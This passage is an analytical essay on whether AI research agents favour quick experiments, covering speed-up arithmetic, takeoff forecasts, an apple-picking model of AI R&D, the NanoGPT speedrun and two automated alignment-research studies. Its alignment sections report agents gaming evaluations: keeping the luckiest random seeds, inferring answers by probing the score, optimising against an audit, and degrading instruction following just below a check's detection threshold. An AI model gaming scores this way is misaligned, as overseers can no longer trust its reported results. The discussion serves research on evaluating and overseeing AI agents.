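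Stored results would make a direct test of transfer practical, and they could also make it practical to train agents on long experiments. A library of 1,000 finished 100-hour runs would take 100,000 machine-hours to build, about 2% of the machine-hours needed to train on 100-hour tasks at Faraday's scale, and every later training run could use it without waiting. An agent could use the library to learn when a slow experiment is worth choosing, but not how to keep a real job running for four days.

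## Models and expert argument: what the preference would mean for long-horizon research

Training agents on slow tasks is expensive, so it matters how much harm a short-horizon preference would do. The harm depends on how much research needs slow experiments and on who decides when to run them.

### How much speed research would lose

Suppose that 30% of the time behind some advance in AI goes into long-horizon research and the rest into quick experiments. Agents then do the quick part ten times as fast and leave the slow part as it was. The work now takes

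0.3 + 0.7 / 10 = 0.37

of the original time, so the whole goes 2.7 times faster. If agents also speed up the slow part threefold, the time falls to 0.1 + 0.07 = 0.17, and the whole goes 5.9 times faster. If a preference for quick experiments were the only difference between these cases, it would cost more than half of the possible speed.

Making the quick work even faster would barely help, because the slow part would still limit the speed-up to 3.3 times even if the quick work took no time at all. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) similarly argues that, as automation advances at the company, the tasks that are hardest to automate take up more of its researchers' effort and become the bottleneck.

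The 30% is only an illustration, and the result is sensitive to it. If slow work were 10% of the total, the two speed-ups would be 5.3 and 8.1. At 50%, they would be 1.8 and 4.6.

Estimates of the overall speed-up are too rough to show what share of research is slow work that agents can't speed up. In its work on the "expenditure horizon", METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, cites self-reported productivity gains of about fourfold and twofold, and notes that both figures come with cautions from their sources. If whole projects really went four times faster, the slow work would have to be less than 25% of the total. But people can get through their daily tasks four times faster without finishing whole projects four times faster.

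The calculation also assumes that an advance needs both kinds of work. If quick experiments can replace slow ones, the loss shrinks or disappears.

| What agents do | Time needed (before agents = 1) | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Speed up quick work tenfold | 0.37 | 2.7 |
| Also speed up slow work threefold | 0.17 | 5.9 |
| Speed up quick work tenfold, and replace a third of the slow work with the same amount of quick work | 0.28 | 3.6 |
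| Speed up quick work tenfold, and replace all the slow work with three times as much quick work | 0.16 | 6.3 |

The agents in the last row never run a slow experiment, yet they do better than agents that speed up both slow and quick experiments. At a tenfold speed-up, replacing slow work with quick work saves time whenever the replacement requires less than ten times as much work. Whether a replacement exists depends on the question. A series of small runs of increasing size can sometimes predict how a large run will turn out, but it may not reveal an instability that appears only late in training.

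Removing the preference might also give less than the 5.9-fold speed-up, because part of slow research is waiting for computers. If half of the slow part is waiting, an agent with no preference for quick experiments that is ten times as fast at everything else would need 0.15 + 0.015 + 0.07 = 0.235 of the original time, a speed-up of 4.3. To go faster, it would have to learn as much from fewer or shorter runs.

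### Research taste in takeoff forecasts

When forecasters of AI progress include research taste in a model, they mean the ability to learn more from each run. In the AI Futures Model, by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, the pace of progress after AI has taken over all coding depends heavily on how fast taste improves as AI systems become more capable. If taste improves fast enough, each doubling of AI's contribution to research comes sooner than the last, even with no other source of acceleration. Kokotajlo and colleagues call this a taste-only singularity.

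Until recently, experts estimated the value for taste using their own judgment. Jaffe and Sherburn replaced that estimate with a trend from their tests of how efficiently models use compute on set research problems. Since December 2025, the compute multiplier in these tests has doubled with every 4.6 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure of general ability. Kokotajlo's settings from August 2026 imply about 8 points per doubling. Over 10,000 simulations, using the measured trend raised the probability of a taste-only singularity from 51% to 88% and moved the median date for artificial superintelligence from mid-2030 to late 2028.

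Jaffe and Sherburn call these results "naive extrapolations, not forecasts". Their tasks are small and quick to score, while frontier research runs at a far larger scale and often has no clean measure of progress. They also gave every model its research problem, so they had to assume that skill at choosing problems improves as fast as skill at designing experiments. If problem choice improves more slowly, they say, their results are upper bounds.

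That assumption could account for most of the change. If overall taste is the geometric mean of the two skills, and problem selection still doubles only every 15.7 points (the rate Jaffe and Sherburn found for experimental skill before December 2025), overall taste would double about every 7.1 points, close to the 8 Kokotajlo already used.

A short-horizon preference would affect such a forecast only if it changed over time. A constant preference would make every model worse at slow research by a similar proportion and leave the growth rate unchanged. Jaffe and Sherburn saw a similar pattern when they hid the score. The multipliers of an older and a newer model fell by similar proportions, which gives no sign that progress is slower on tasks without a score. A preference that grew with each round of RL would lower the growth rate, and tasks that fit into 40 GPU-hours might not reveal it.

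The compute multiplier now doubles every three months, while the models' final scores relative to the experts' have doubled only every 14.6 months, with no clear acceleration. The two measures have different units, so the slower doubling is not a weakness in itself. But the recent acceleration is in how soon models reach a given result, and the quality of the final result may matter more for long-horizon research.

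Some of the study's biases work in the opposite direction. The best model cost about a thirtieth as much per run as the experts, and Jaffe and Sherburn did little to tune the software around it. They also suggest that the large companies may not yet train directly for experimental taste.

A second forecasting exercise used a model from *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a study of when AI research could keep accelerating without human help. In the model, this happens only if research effort grows by about 0.154 (in logarithmic terms) for each point on the capabilities index. The study estimated growth of about 0.09 from reported productivity gains. Better choice of experiments would add at most 0.151 in experimental compute, and that gain is weighted by the share of spending that goes to experiments run by AI.

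If research were fully automated, progress would sustain itself under most of the values that the economic study considers plausible for the return to better researchers. Progress would sustain itself only in the upper half of that range if a third of research spending still went to people, and not at all if experiments also took more than about 30% of spending. If agents remained poor at choosing slow experiments, for whatever reason, companies would have to keep paying people to choose them, and one of the main assumptions behind the more explosive forecasts would not hold.

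### Shallow and deep improvements

The takeoff models above treat a gain from a changed setting and a gain from a new idea the same if they save the same compute. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) distinguishes them. It compares research to people and robots picking apples from one tree, where the robots are cheap and fast but can reach only the lower branches.

Let *h* be the share of possible improvements that agents are able to find, *x* the money spent on agents and *y* the money spent on people. With *a* and *p* as the rates at which agents and people find improvements, the share still undiscovered is

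*h* × exp(−*ax* − *py*) + (1 − *h*) × exp(−*py*).

For example, suppose agents can find 60% of the improvements and find them ten times as fast as people for the same money (*h* = 0.6, *a* = 10, *p* = 1). Agents working alone soon find nearly everything within their reach and then stall, with 40% undiscovered. People working alone find 60% after spending 0.92 units and continue to find more. The best plan is to spend the first 0.26 units on agents, by which point they have found 93% of what they can reach, and everything after that on people.

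In this model, each new generation of agents brings a burst of progress, followed by a return to the old pace. Cunningham and Shetty estimate that the burst equals about a week of professional work in one passage and about a month in another, both on a loose reading of the evidence. Running the same agents again doesn't repeat the gain. For progress to sustain itself, each doubling in the length of task agents can manage would have to produce more than one further doubling in the next generation.

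Cunningham and Shetty depict pretraining (the large first stage of training a language model) as an area where agents can achieve relatively little, arguably because feedback is slow and testing whether a change works at scale is expensive. They expect agents to do better at improving prompts and harnesses, where they can test ideas cheaply.

This division resembles the one a short-horizon preference would produce, but *h* measures what agents are able to find. An agent with the preference could leave slow improvements undiscovered despite being able to find them. Researchers could test for this by ordering the agent to run the slow experiments. If it then found the improvements, lack of ability was not the obstacle.

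Deep improvements also don't have to be slow. In a note for METR (2026), Shetty classified the 77 records set between May 2024 and March 2026 in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition to train a small language model to a fixed loss as fast as possible on eight GPUs. Contestants have cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speed-up. Shallow and moderate changes, such as adjusting a setting or adopting a new software library, account for roughly 21 of the 31. If the contributions multiply, as Shetty's other breakdown implies, deeper ideas contributed a factor of only about 1.5.

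The most fundamental of them, an optimiser called Muon, cut the training time from 31.4 minutes to 24.9. Developers later used it in far larger models, including the trillion-parameter Kimi K2. Runs of under an hour were therefore enough to demonstrate a breakthrough, but confirming that it worked at scale required large runs.

This is good evidence for the optimistic view that quick experiments can produce most of the progress, but there are two reasons for caution. Many early records used techniques that researchers had already published, some of which may have taken slow experiments to develop. Invention also became more important later in the contest, when a third of the records introduced a new idea, compared with one of the first 20.

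Four of the records credit an AI system alongside a person. All four used imported or adapted ideas, and none was deep. But four records would contain no invention about 20% of the time even if AI systems invented as often as the later contestants in general. The record list also omits failed attempts, so it can't show whether agents tried deeper ideas. In its work on the expenditure horizon, METR says that agents may do well on "toy" problems without being able to improve the highly optimised algorithms that large companies use.

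### Alignment research with a score

Alignment research aims to make AI systems behave as people intend, including systems more capable than the people overseeing them. Much of this research has no obvious way to score results. Two studies on Anthropic's alignment blog show how well agents can do when researchers supply a score.

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents a problem that resembles humans supervising a more capable AI. A weak model with half a billion parameters labels training data, with many mistakes, and the agents must use those labels to train a stronger model with four billion parameters. A method's score is the share it recovers of the performance gap between the weak model and the strong model trained on correct labels. If the weak model were right 60% of the time and the strong model 80%, a method that reached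 70% would score 0.5.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 within five days, using 800 agent-hours and about $18,000. Each training run took less than two hours, and the agents could submit their predictions for scoring as often as they liked.

Unlimited scoring makes the 0.97 less reliable, because some agents tried many random seeds and kept the luckiest, and others worked out correct answers by changing one prediction at a time and watching the score. The best method also worked on separate maths and coding datasets, but another top method worked only on maths. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the agents' top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, the gain was 0.5 points, within the noise.

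*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) extended the approach to ten problems, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts designed to defeat a model's safeguards). For each problem, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 had up to 48 hours to improve a small model's scores on three to five benchmarks. Each method had about 30 minutes of training on one GPU. The evaluation software rejected methods that clearly damaged general ability.

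The top-scoring method beat the untrained model on a held-out benchmark for all ten problems. The methods selected for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger and mostly improved behaviour in conversations where another model tested for the failure.

For comparison, 28 safety researchers had up to eight hours each to propose methods for seven of the ten problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a fair contest, because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results. Luck also inflates the agents' score, because it was the best of roughly 150 scored methods. A monitor flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods for cheating, mostly for rerunning the same method to try to get a better score, but none of these became a reported result.

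Even among the things the study measured, the agents improved what counted towards their score while instruction following got worse. The winning methods for all ten problems lowered scores on a test of it, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of the problems. They still passed the check on general ability because it could detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points.

Chen and colleagues also tried the method on a model close to the frontier. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 and tested over 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best solution reached 65% on an automated behavioural audit, compared with 72% for the released model. Sonnet 5 had been optimising against that kind of audit, so the result may overstate how much behaviour improved in general.

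Both studies left out questions whose answers nobody knows how to score. Chen and colleagues chose problems with public benchmarks and set aside harder ones, such as how to supervise work that people can't evaluate, or how to uncover information that a model has learned but that doesn't appear in its answers. They did not test whether the improvements would persist after extensive RL on other tasks, or look for failures too rare or too new to have a benchmark.

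### The worry about neglected questions

Chen and colleagues warn that alignment may improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get. Some failures might appear only when an agent works for days, and researchers may need many long runs to see them reliably. Their five agents scored about 150 methods per problem in at most two days. If each method took a week to test, the agents would need 30 weeks to test that many.

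This could happen even if agents had no preference about time, because people would choose problems that agents can make progress on. A short-horizon preference would make it worse. An agent with a free choice of alignment questions would pick those with a benchmark, and an agent given a slow question might turn it into a quick one.

A reasonable reply is that no field can wait for final outcomes when it trains researchers. A drug company can't wait for a clinical trial before each update to its model, and an AI developer can't wait until its next frontier model is finished to find out whether a new method helped. Scores can mislead in capability research too, since leaked test data or a benchmark chosen to favor a method can make it look good. Every field has to train on quicker substitutes and hope that the resulting judgment carries over. Companies therefore have a commercial reason to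 solve the problem, and a solution might also work for alignment.

The reply is right that most alignment work is no harder to judge than other research. Reviewers can check whether an experiment is sound, whether others build on it, and whether a tool works under its stated assumptions. The special difficulty in alignment is knowing whether those assumptions will hold for systems more capable than any that exist.

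But the problem may be worse for some alignment research than for other fields. Clinical trials and large training runs eventually show whether the quick substitute was misleading, and developers can then correct it. For some alignment questions, the equivalent result might arrive only after someone has deployed a dangerous system. Companies also have less commercial incentive to teach agents to do slow research if quick experiments are good enough for improving capabilities, because they could get most of the benefits of automation without it.

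### Who sets the agenda

Agents' preference for quick experiments would do less damage if people chose the research questions, as they mostly do now. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had built an automated research intern, by which it means a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction. People there still set the priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up. Over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

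OpenAI also reports that high-level planning makes up a minimal share of the text its agents produce. This is weaker evidence of human control than it sounds, because a decision about what to study takes few words. An agent could also influence priorities without planning, by telling a researcher after a small test that an idea doesn't work.

The Decoder, a technology news site, notes that METR's study of the expenditure horizon measured agents working alone, while researchers typically use AI as a tool. A person who knows when a long run is worthwhile can make up for an agent that would never suggest one.

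Wen and colleagues hope that agents will take over well-specified problems and people will move to vaguer, riskier ones. The speed-up depends heavily on whether people do move. For example, a laboratory might have 30% of its staff on slow work and 70% on quick work, with both teams due to finish at the same time. If agents complete the quick work ten times as fast but the slow team stays the same size, the work as a whole finishes no sooner.

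If agents took over all of the quick team's work, its members could join the slow team. The slow project would then run 3.3 times as fast, assuming its speed rises in proportion to its staff. But if managers were so impressed by the quick results that they cut the slow team from 30% of staff to 20%, the project would take 50% longer than it did before the laboratory used agents. Managers who prefer short-horizon work could therefore do as much harm as agents that do.

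It is also unclear how much human direction improves the agents' work. Wen and colleagues found that giving each agent a different, loosely described direction sped up progress and raised the final score, because agents without directions soon converged on a few approaches such as self-training. Chen and colleagues found no benefit from starting agents on specific ideas from experienced researchers. Agents in both studies had no slow experiments to choose, so their judgment is least tested there, and human guidance might still matter most for those experiments.

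Companies could check whether research is moving towards quick experiments. OpenAI says the number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026, though its available compute also grew. The increase could mean that agents have removed the drudgery from every kind of research, or that researchers are running many more small tests and fewer large ones. Comparing the distribution of experiment lengths before and after researchers adopted agents would help distinguish these explanations. Comparing experiments people proposed with those agents proposed, at the same compute budget, would show whether the agents were driving the change.
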